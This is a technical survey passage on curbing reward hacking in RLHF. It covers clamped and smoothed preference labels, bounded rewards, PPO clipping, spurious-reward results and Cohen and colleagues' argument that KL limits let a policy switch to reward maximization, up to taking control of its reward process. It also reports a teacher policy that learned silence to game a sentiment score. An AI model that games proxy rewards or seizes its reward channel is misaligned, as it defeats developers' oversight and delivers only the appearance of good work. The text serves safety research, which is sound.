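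Preference data can make a preference look certain when it isn't. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour A 51% of the time, and a single label always looks certain. Preference datasets often have just one label for each pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed this effect with three possible answers and one comparison for each pair, in which the first answer beat both others and the second beat the third. After 18,000 updates, DPO gave the first answer almost every time, at every penalty strength they tried. An answer that never won a comparison lost all its probability, even if the data contained only one comparison involving it.

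Training a separate reward model gives some accidental protection. Its rewards would also have to be infinite to fit labels of 0 or 1 perfectly, but developers regularize the network and stop training it long before that. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial for keeping the policy near the reference model, and that DPO loses it. Clamping deliberately sets a finite target, so the protection no longer depends on how long the reward model trains. Developers could clamp DPO's labels in the same way.

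Their own solution, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes the reward instead of the labels. A response's reward is the probability that people prefer it to a response drawn at random from the data distribution. Suppose there are two equally likely responses and people always prefer the first. The first then has a reward of 0.75, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, and the second has a reward of 0.25. The gap of 0.5 is about the same as for a Bradley–Terry label of 0.62. The policy gives the preferred response 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1, so the penalty has an effect again.

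These rewards always lie between 0 and 1, so at the optimum the odds between any two responses can change by a factor of at most exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This limit also applies to pairs that nobody compared, but it assumes that the data are enough to determine the true preference probabilities for all responses. With a limited dataset, IPO targets the same change in log odds, 1/(2β), for every labelled pair, and these changes can again add up along a chain of pairs. IPO still overoptimized in Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiments.

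### Label smoothing

Clamping a hard label is a form of label smoothing, an older technique that moves a fraction ε of the probability from the chosen answer to the others. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show that for a comparison between two responses, the smoothed loss is

−log P + ε · g,

where P and g are again the predicted preference and the reward gap. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the second charges the reward model for every unit of gap. The two balance at P = 1 − ε. A hard label clamped to 0.6 is therefore the same as smoothing with ε = 0.4. The two methods treat soft labels differently, since a clamp leaves a label of 0.55 alone while smoothing moves it closer to 0.5.

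Wang and colleagues mostly used a much weaker setting, ε = 0.1, which allows a gap of 2.2. Adding smoothing to an ordinary reward model that writes its verdict as text raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 80.0% to 80.7% with 8 billion parameters and from 78.8% to 79.0% with 3 billion. On a second test, it lowered the larger model's accuracy by 0.8 points and raised the smaller one's by 0.9. Their full method, which first trains the model to write pairs of responses, reached 85.1% on RewardBench with the larger model and 83.6% with the smaller, and they found smoothing critical to it. These figures measure how well a reward model chooses between given responses, and a small change in accuracy is weak evidence of how far a policy could exploit the model.

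A reward model can be useful even if the gaps between its scores are the wrong size. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a related family of losses can learn the correct ranking of responses from noisy labels, and that a correct ranking is enough to improve the policy. This result does not help when the judge consistently ranks an exploit first. Smoothing also does little for pairs of responses with no meaningful preference between them. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that such pairs should not push the policy in either direction, but if the judge reasons its way to a winner anyway, a clamped label of 0.6 still pushes the policy towards that response.

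Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Constitutional AI*, tested several clamping bands under a deliberately harmful objective. A band of 0.4 to 0.6 raised the coherence of responses by 15%, from 2.82 without clamping to 3.24, on a five-point scale scored by another model. However, their loss clamps the reward model's prediction, P, instead of the label. As written, the loss is constant whenever P is outside the band, so it has no gradient there. If the reward model gives the better response a probability of only 0.1, training does nothing to correct it. Under Anthropic's version, the slope for the same mistake would be 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so training would push P strongly upward.

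### Bounded rewards

Developers can also leave the labels unchanged and limit the reward model's output. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the score of a reference response from the policy's score, then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response is better than the reference. This reward rises quickly at first and then flattens. A lead of 5 over the reference response earns 0.993 and a lead of 6 earns 0.998, so the policy gains almost nothing from raising an already high score.

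This bound holds for every response, including those unlike anything in the training data, and it rules out the unlimited gains that heavy-tailed errors make possible. But it depends on the KL penalty, as clamping does. Fu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005, at which a reward gap of 1 can change the odds by a factor of exp(200), or 7 × 10⁸⁶. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier used the logarithm of a similar probability, and this logarithm has an upper limit but no lower one. Policies trained with it needed a weaker KL penalty to reach the same divergence as policies trained on the raw reward, because they stop diverging further to improve responses whose reward has levelled off.

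Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and compared each policy with its starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on the raw reward won 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length, and the one trained on the bounded reward won 70.8%. The policy trained on a reward clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average won 0.0%. Clipping probably failed because the average rises as the policy exploits the reward model, which also raises the ceiling.

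The bounded reward kept its high win rate through a second pass, while the win rates of two of the best competing methods fell. Fu and colleagues describe this as delaying reward hacking, which gives developers more time to stop training. They also found that the reward model's estimated preference tracked an outside judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8, which is a reason to distrust very confident preferences in general.

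The protection was weaker with GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B with the raw reward, the policy's win rate fell from 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising. With the bounded reward, the win rate still fell, to about 62%. Fu and colleagues think the method works mainly by stabilizing the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict future reward and GRPO doesn't use. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also weaken the protection, since it enlarges the small differences that remain between responses once the reward has flattened.

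## PPO clipping limits the speed of change, not the distance

PPO clipping limits how fast the policy can change, unlike clamped labels and bounded rewards, which limit what it can gain. PPO reuses each batch of responses because generating them takes much longer than updating the policy. The batch becomes less reliable for further updates as the policy moves away from the version that generated it, so developers use clipping to limit that movement.

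### The clipped objective

For each token in the batch, let w be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. Let A be the token's advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. In GRPO, A is the response's advantage over its group, so every token in the response has the same A. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

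min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where the clip function replaces a value of w outside the band with the nearest end of the band. A common choice is ε = 0.2, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.2. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that the formula simplifies to min(w · A, A + ε|A|). The objective for a token starts at A, when w is 1, and can rise by at most ε|A|.

| Advantage | w below 0.8 | w from 0.8 to 1.2 | w above 1.2 |
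|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | w · A, training raises the token's probability | w · A, training raises it | Constant at 1.2A, no push |
| Negative | Constant at 0.8A, no push | w · A, training lowers it | w · A, training lowers it |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its probability ratio has left the clipping range in the direction its advantage favours. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the gradient still corrects it. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed this correction by clipping without taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped objectives, and the method performed extremely badly.

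*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that clipping never affects the first update of a round, because w is still 1 for every token. If developers make only one update per batch, clipping does nothing. Even with several updates, it usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens in GRPO, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025).

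### Fifty rounds at the limit

The formula doesn't include the reference model, so changes can compound from round to round. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference model, and each round raises its probability by the full factor of 1.2. The table groups all other tokens together as a single alternative.

| Rounds | Probability of the token | KL from the previous round's policy (nats) | KL from the reference model (nats) |
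|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 0.0038 | 0.00006 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.024 | 0.0004 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 8.1 |

No round moves the policy more than 0.08 nats, and the changes over all 50 rounds sum to only about 0.2 nats. But the policy ends 8.1 nats from the reference model, because KL divergences between successive policies don't add up to the divergence between the first and the last. A developer who monitored only the change per round would see nothing unusual until near the end.

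A lower starting probability adds little delay. At the same rate, a token with a reference probability of one in a million would approach certainty after about 76 rounds, and one in a trillion after about 152. In practice, the policy must also sample the token before training can reinforce it, which would slow the early rounds. Like a KL penalty with reference resets, clipping therefore only delays exploits.

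The limit also applies to each token separately, so it is very loose for whole responses. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1.2 times as probable in one round, the whole response becomes about 4 × 10³⁹ times as probable, provided its original probability was low enough.

### Why the limit on each round is soft

The flat parts of the objective don't bound the ratio w. With a positive advantage, a ratio of 1.2 and a ratio of 1,000 give the same value. According to Liu, ratios stay moderate in practice because every ratio starts at 1, all tokens share one network, many runs include a KL penalty, and advantages are noisy.

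Noise helps limit the ratio w when the same token sometimes has a positive advantage and sometimes a negative one. Suppose the advantage A is 2 half of the time and −1 the other half. The average objective is 0.5 at w = 1, 0.6 at w = 1.2 and 0.45 at w = 1.5. It peaks at exactly w = 1.2 because clipping stops the gain from the positive samples from growing past that point, while the loss from the negative ones keeps growing. An exploit that always beats its group's average never has a negative advantage, so noise does not limit its ratio.

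Wang and colleagues proved that a token whose probability ratio is already outside the clipping range can be pushed further out. The token's own part of the objective is flat, but updates for other tokens still change the shared weights. If the overall gradient points in a direction that moves the clipped token's ratio outwards, any small enough step will push it further from the range. This condition held for 25% to 45% of a million samples from benchmark tasks, depending on the task. On almost every task, some ratios exceeded 4, although the upper limit was 1.2.

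They also proved that the KL divergence between successive policies can be infinite even if w stays inside the band. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. A new policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 leaves w at 1 for that token. But the KL divergence averaged over the old policy's choices is infinite, because the new policy gives the second token zero probability. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Simple Policy Optimization* that this is an extreme case with a single sample. In a large batch, half the average of |w − 1| estimates the total variation, which is the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. Ratios near 1 across a large batch therefore indicate a small change, but clipping cannot guarantee such ratios.

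Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot and measured how far its policy moved with each update. They compared PPO with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that directly limits the KL divergence between successive policies. They tested PPO both with and without the details that standard code adds to the core algorithm, such as rescaling rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and capping the size of the gradient. In both versions of PPO, the largest probability ratios between successive policies repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit.

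In both versions, the average KL divergence between successive policies still stayed small compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07. It rose throughout training without the extra details, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the size of each step depends heavily on how developers optimize the clipped objective, not just on the objective itself. All these runs used well-tuned settings, so a badly chosen learning rate could lead to a larger divergence.

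### Large vocabularies

Those experiments used small networks and simple tasks. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at each step. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a limit on ratios works badly here. If a token goes from a probability of 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only 0.1% of the probability has moved. If another token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, which is inside the band, so PPO doesn't clip it even though 19% of the probability has moved.

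Small numerical differences make this worse. Developers often use one program to generate responses and another to train the policy, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. For rare tokens, these differences make the probability ratio fluctuate widely, while the total variation distance stays stable.

Qi and colleagues therefore propose a rule that removes the push when the estimated divergence between the old and new policies gets too large. Calculating the full divergence would take too much memory, so one version estimates it from just two categories, the sampled token and all other tokens combined, and another tracks the most likely tokens. In their tests on competition mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training was more stable and efficient with this rule than with GRPO and clipping.

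For rare exploits, however, PPO's strict limit on unlikely tokens may be an advantage. It is a weak, per-round version of the cap that makes quantilizers safe. Raising a token's probability a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001, takes 26 rounds under PPO's limit, but a rule based on total variation could allow it in one.

Qi and colleagues also worked out what theory guarantees about a single round. The gain in average reward is at least

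estimated gain − 2R · T(T − 1) · D²,

where the estimate comes from the old policy's responses, R is the largest possible size of the reward, T is the maximum length in tokens, and D is the largest total variation at any position. With R = 1, T = 500 and D = 0.01, the formula subtracts about 50 from a gain that cannot exceed 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their second bound uses the total variation summed over a typical response, and it still subtracts 20 if the total variation is 0.01 at each of 500 positions. So the guarantee is useful only for much smaller steps. It also concerns the reward used in training, which means that it protects the proxy reward and not the true one.

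### A penalty in place of clipping

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the clipped objective with one that Xie and colleagues had developed for simulated tasks:

w · A − (|A| / 2ε) · (w − 1)².

Its slope is A − |A| · (w − 1)/ε, which is zero at w = 1 + ε when A is positive and at w = 1 − ε when A is negative. The best ratio is therefore at the edge of the same band, but the gradient now pulls a token's ratio back if it goes past that edge. With A = 1, ε = 0.2 and w = 1.5, the slope is −1.5, whereas the clipped objective's slope is 0.

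They first trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, using each batch for up to 16 updates. When training started from the base models, GRPO collapsed at 8 updates per batch for the two smaller models and at 16 for the largest. With the quadratic penalty, the smallest model collapsed at 16 instead of 8, the largest still collapsed at 16, and the middle one never collapsed. Accuracy was otherwise similar with and without the penalty, except that the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models did worse with it on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, apparently because they more often left answers unfinished or switched language.

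The difference was larger when a reward model graded the answers. Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a standard recipe and changed only the objective. In the table, the AlpacaEval columns show how often a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline's, before and after adjusting for length. IFEval tests whether answers follow exact instructions, and the last column averages six tests of general ability.

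| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | IFEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Clipping, with KL penalty | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| Clipping, no KL penalty | 16.4 | 8.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| Quadratic, with KL penalty | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Quadratic, no KL penalty | 16.1 | 11.6 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

With clipping, responses grew longer as the reward rose, and much of the apparent improvement disappeared after adjustment for length. With the quadratic penalty, length stayed stable and the model lost less of its earlier ability. Çağatan and colleagues blame clipping for the exploitation of length, but reward also rose quickly and then levelled off under clipping, while it rose slowly and steadily under the penalty. They plotted the KL divergence between successive policies, which does not show whether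 the two runs ended equally far from the starting model. A clipped run that stopped earlier might have done as well as the run with the penalty.

The quadratic penalty measures change from the policy at the start of the round, so it doesn't limit the total distance either. A token could still follow the path in the 50-round table.

### Does clipping reduce exploits anyway?

In OpenAI's gold-reward experiment, PPO's limit on how much the policy changes each round also slowed the growth of KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues report that this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they do not know why. The evidence is only suggestive, because they compared runs with and without the KL penalty but did not test PPO without clipping.

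*ODIN* (2024), a study by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, tested how clipping affects the way policies exploit a reward model's preference for longer answers, which they often learn to do. A judge may also favor longer answers, so the researchers trained many policies and compared the best scores at each response length. With a smaller ε, the best policies' margin of wins over losses against the original model grew by about 2.5 percentage points. This advantage became unclear when the researchers also clipped the reward, and they could not find a simple rule for choosing ε.

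Another comparison in the study weakens the case for clipping. The researchers updated the policy on 32 responses at a time, from batches of 32, 64 or 256. In a batch of 32, every response is fresh and clipping has no effect. In a batch of 256, seven-eighths of the updates use responses from an older version of the policy. The larger batches led to longer responses, and scores near the original length were lower than with fresh responses. The researchers had expected older responses to reduce exploitation, because an older policy has had less time to learn exploits. So a tighter clip helped in runs that reused old responses, but using only fresh responses, where clipping has no effect, worked at least as well.

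### Random rewards

Clipping may also favour some responses over others regardless of the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with a reward that was randomly 0 or 1. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when training rewarded correct answers and 24.1 points when it rewarded only wrong ones. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little or got worse with random or wrong-answer rewards.

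The effects of random rewards should cancel out, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and a correct answer is as likely to lose probability as to gain it. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping prevents this. The upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, so a token at 0.85 can't reach it, while a token at 0.02 reaches it after gaining only 0.004. Training with random rewards would therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. If so, clipping would hold back exploits that the starting model rarely produces but encourage those it produces often.

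Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, neither this share nor accuracy increased reliably over 650 steps, though runs varied widely and some improved by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but they present clipping bias as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

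Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model and settings and came to a different conclusion. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence than this calculation, because random signals largely cancel over many updates while a consistent bias accumulates. If every correction were a seventeenth as large as the noise and pointed the same way, the accumulated correction would exceed the accumulated noise after about 17², or 289, updates.

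They did find that clipping made the policy's responses less varied under random rewards. Entropy, a measure of that variety, fell with clipping and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the upper clipping limit reduces entropy and the lower one increases it. It argues that falling entropy explains the gains from random rewards across many model families. Chen and colleagues disagree, because accuracy could rise or fall whether entropy rose or fell.

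Their explanation is that random rewards help strong models on easy problems. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 improved under random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains. In their analysis, random rewards waste less of the training signal when most of a group's answers are already correct. This explains why random rewards would harm a strong model less, but not why they would improve it. The Llama experiment also showed clipping stabilizing training, as intended. Without clipping, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 when the gradients became enormous.

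Memorized test questions may also explain the gains from random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. On one uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. According to the review, the question is still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

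Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the size of the gains. They argue that papers on this kind of training, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured the original models' accuracy incorrectly, and that training should at least beat improvements that don't require it, such as putting worked examples in the prompt. The results in *Spurious Rewards* give some support to this criticism. The paper's model was so sensitive to its prompt that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its accuracy before training. Without any training, making the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, which is more than two-thirds of the gain from training with random rewards.

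## A KL limit to a model that imitates trusted people

Unlike PPO clipping, a KL limit measured from a fixed reference model bounds the policy's total distance from that model. Developers would ideally keep the policy close to people they trust, but they only have a model trained to predict those people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable optimizer can stay close to this model while doing things that none of those people would ever do.

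### Close to the prediction, far from the people

Their simplest argument uses only two outcomes, pressing a button or not pressing it. Suppose trusted people never press the button, and a model that imitates them presses it 1% of the time. Training a model to predict people reduces KL(people, model), which averages over what the people do. Here it is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the model looks almost perfect. If the policy is an exact copy of the model, KL(policy, model) is zero, but KL(policy, people) is infinite because the policy sometimes presses the button and the people never do.

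So KL divergence has no triangle inequality. With ordinary distances, if A is within a mile of B and B is within a mile of C, then A is within two miles of C. With KL divergence, a policy can be close to the model, and the people can be close to the model, while the policy is infinitely far from the people. Optimization makes this worse, since a policy allowed to move just 1 nat from the model can press the button 36% of the time.

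The model's 1% adds almost nothing to its training loss, because predictive training mainly penalizes a model for giving too little probability to things people do, not for spreading a little over things they never do. More data shrinks this excess probability in familiar situations. In an unfamiliar situation, the model has little evidence about what the people would do, so a careful predictor should keep some probability on many actions they would never take.

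### A fixed price for switching to reward maximization

The paper's main theorem shows how much an optimizer can do with that leftover probability. It concerns an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that might be generating the behaviour it observes. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The predictor updates these weights by Bayes' rule and uses them to average the programs' predictions.

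Let E be an event that has never happened before. Any program in the average has an edited version that behaves the same until E happens, then chooses whatever actions earn the most reward. The edit adds Δ bits to describe E, the reward, the search for good actions and the level of reward to aim for. The edited program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of earlier data can change the ratio of their weights. Every program has an edited version, and when E happens, the edited versions together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The predictor must then give every sequence of later actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward maximizer gives it. The log of the density ratio is never more than Δ · log 2, and so

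KL(reward maximizer, predictor) ≤ Δ · log 2 ≈ 0.69Δ nats.

(The printed theorem has Δ/log 2, or 1.44Δ, which is looser than the proof allows.)

A policy can therefore imitate people without adding any KL divergence until E happens, then switch to maximizing reward. The switch adds an amount of divergence that doesn't depend on how long the policy keeps maximizing reward. If the KL limit allows that amount, an ideal optimizer will earn at least as much reward as this policy. A quantilizer with q = 2^−Δ would not rule out the switch either, because the switch makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as probable.

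This is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is a bad sign. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. "Maximize the sum of the rewards" is a short instruction, even if following it takes elaborate actions that no human would take.

The switch may still require a large KL divergence by the standards of current fine-tuning. If the edit takes 1,000 bits, the divergence could be as much as 693 nats, while a typical limit for a single response is closer to 10. But the theorem's limit covers everything the agent ever does. An agent allowed an average of 0.01 nats per token would have a total allowance of 693 nats after 69,300 tokens.

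### Why more human data barely helps

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data matters only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event in an adult's past month with the simplest one in their second month of life. They proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

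The proof uses the facts that reaching a particular time step is itself an event and that some huge numbers have short descriptions. The first power of two after a million is 2²⁰, and the first after a trillion is 2⁴⁰. Specifying the exponent 40 takes about one bit more than specifying 20. With a million times as much data, a switch at the next power of two would therefore require only about 0.7 nats more KL divergence.

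The biggest limitation Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in this result is that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. They reply that it formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about real predictors as they become more careful. They also point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Neither point shows that a real network would assign as much probability to a switch as the theorem requires, which would have to be tested by experiment.

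### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on conversations between a teacher and a student. The reference model was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. It wrote the student's replies, and a policy built on it wrote the teacher's. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the policy received this score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

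The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty but struggled to find a coefficient that worked. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. So they built a hard limit into the policy's architecture. One output of the network sets how much of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token, and the program blends the network's proposed distribution with the reference model's so that the token uses that amount. Three policies had a budget of 20 nats per episode and four had 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it earned much less reward than the others.

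The policies learned to produce empty lines. The student usually replied with an empty line too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty lines use few tokens, so a silent conversation collects many of these scores before the episode ends. The 20-nat policies also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more. The 10-nat policies didn't have enough KL budget for that switch and couldn't keep the student silent every time, but they still used almost all of their budget to start the silence.

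Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. The first silent reply is improbable under Mixtral, but Mixtral tends to continue patterns in its context, so after several silent replies it predicts another. This is the one-time initial increase in KL divergence that the theorem describes.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the more heavily optimized policy of each pair.

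| Question | 20 nats over reference model | 10 nats over reference model | 20 nats over 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% | 29.0% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one real conversation in 22,000, the frequency that corresponds to 10 nats. If they are right, the policy stayed within 10 nats of the model but was more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates. This is their judgment about the training data, which they did not measure. Text from the web probably includes blank templates and damaged transcripts, and Mixtral may have been predicting those correctly.

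The experiment also doesn't test one step of the theory, that reward-maximizing behaviour is usually simple enough for a network to give it appreciable probability. Silence is simple and probably earns close to the maximum reward, but it is not simple because it maximizes reward. Cohen and colleagues say that both the reference model and the training were too weak to produce the full failure.

### Total KL and KL per token

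The KL divergence of a whole episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so with a fixed total, a longer episode has a lower average per token. Cohen and colleagues tested whether this keeps the policy closer to normal behaviour by training the policies further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total limits. Silent replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Once the policy has used the divergence needed to switch to silence, a longer episode only gives it more time to benefit.

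They conclude that developers should think about total KL instead of KL per token. A seemingly strict limit of 0.04 nats per token allows 20 nats over a 500-token response and 2,000 nats over a 50,000-token agent task.

A penalty on the total KL can fail in a similar way when rewards accumulate. Suppose starting a bad habit adds 20 nats of KL, continuing it adds none, and each reply with the habit gets 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 2, and the extra reward matches it after 20 replies. The earlier bound, KL ≤ R/β, still holds, but the largest possible reward R grows with the length of the episode.

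### Total variation distance does worse

Cohen and colleagues also considered a limit on total variation distance, the share of probability that has moved, and found it much less safe than a KL limit. They proved that an optimizer under this limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected reward, because moving a given amount of probability uses up the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it.

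Under a total variation limit of 0.1, the policy in the three-answer example would move ten percentage points of probability from the ordinary answer to the exploit, raising the exploit from 1% to 11% and lowering true reward from 0.28 to 0.18. This problem remains even if the reference model imitates people perfectly. If the people never do something, the same limit still lets the policy do it 10% of the time, while any finite KL limit measured from the people themselves rules it out.

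### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues therefore keep KL divergence but propose a different reference model, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). Like the idealized predictor, this imitator assigns weights to many models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

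For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability. For example, if one leading model gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks the demonstrator to act 20% of the time.

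Write μ for the demonstrator's probabilities and ν for the imitator's. As long as the correct model of the demonstrator is among the leading ones, ν is never larger than μ. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger density ratio, so for any policy π,

KL(π, ν) ≥ KL(π, μ).

The correct model of the demonstrator stays among the leading models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. While it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, because it uses the minimum probability across the leading models. Programs that switch to maximizing reward may also be among the leading models, but they cannot raise this minimum. Every policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. An action that the demonstrator would never take has zero probability under the imitator, so no finite KL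 limit allows it.

The imitator also asks for help less and less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all time steps, has a finite expected total. For example, asking with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy this and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

They tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with 531,441 possible models of the agent's habits. About 12,300 of the 32,768 steps required a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker. If all the models start with equal weight, its bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768.

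Nobody knows how to compute a faithful approximation of this imitator for a language model. One could train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant hypothesis about the people. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a practical method that favours outputs to which several models give similar probabilities and otherwise abstains. However, Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models may shrink exponentially as outputs get longer.

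The guarantee also requires the imitator to consider the correct model of the demonstrator, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. Setting α requires an estimate of that model's starting weight. The leading models may disagree so much that no policy stays within the limit, and the agent then has to stop and wait for a person. The bound on requests for help applies to the imitator acting alone, so an optimizer that seeks out unfamiliar situations might need help more often. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out inhuman behaviour could also limit how far a system surpasses people.

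Another option is to make the reward model pessimistic, which reduces reliance on a reference model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, a policy trained on a reward model with deliberately cautious scores did better without a KL penalty than with one. This result doesn't include the pessimistic imitator's guarantee about what the policy will never do.

### Replies and later work

In a forum thread on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter questions whether imitation is the weak point, arguing that a situation familiar enough to extrapolate what deserves reward is probably familiar enough to extrapolate normal behaviour. Someone replies that reward can be extrapolated further than behaviour, since a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. On that view, a reference model that rules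 out unfamiliar behaviour would also rule out much of what makes reinforcement learning useful.

Another comment compares the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes fool a classifier, and suggests applying the KL penalty to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens. A conversation in which nobody speaks would look strange in summary. But summarizing the outputs of two models in the same way cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so a policy within 10 nats of Mixtral on full transcripts is also within 10 nats on summaries. The suggestion could help only if the summary probabilities came from a separate model that predicts people more accurately.

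The danger comes from optimizing against an imitator. The simple, inhuman behaviours are rare when we sample from it directly, and only an optimizer would search for them. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, and reject them all.

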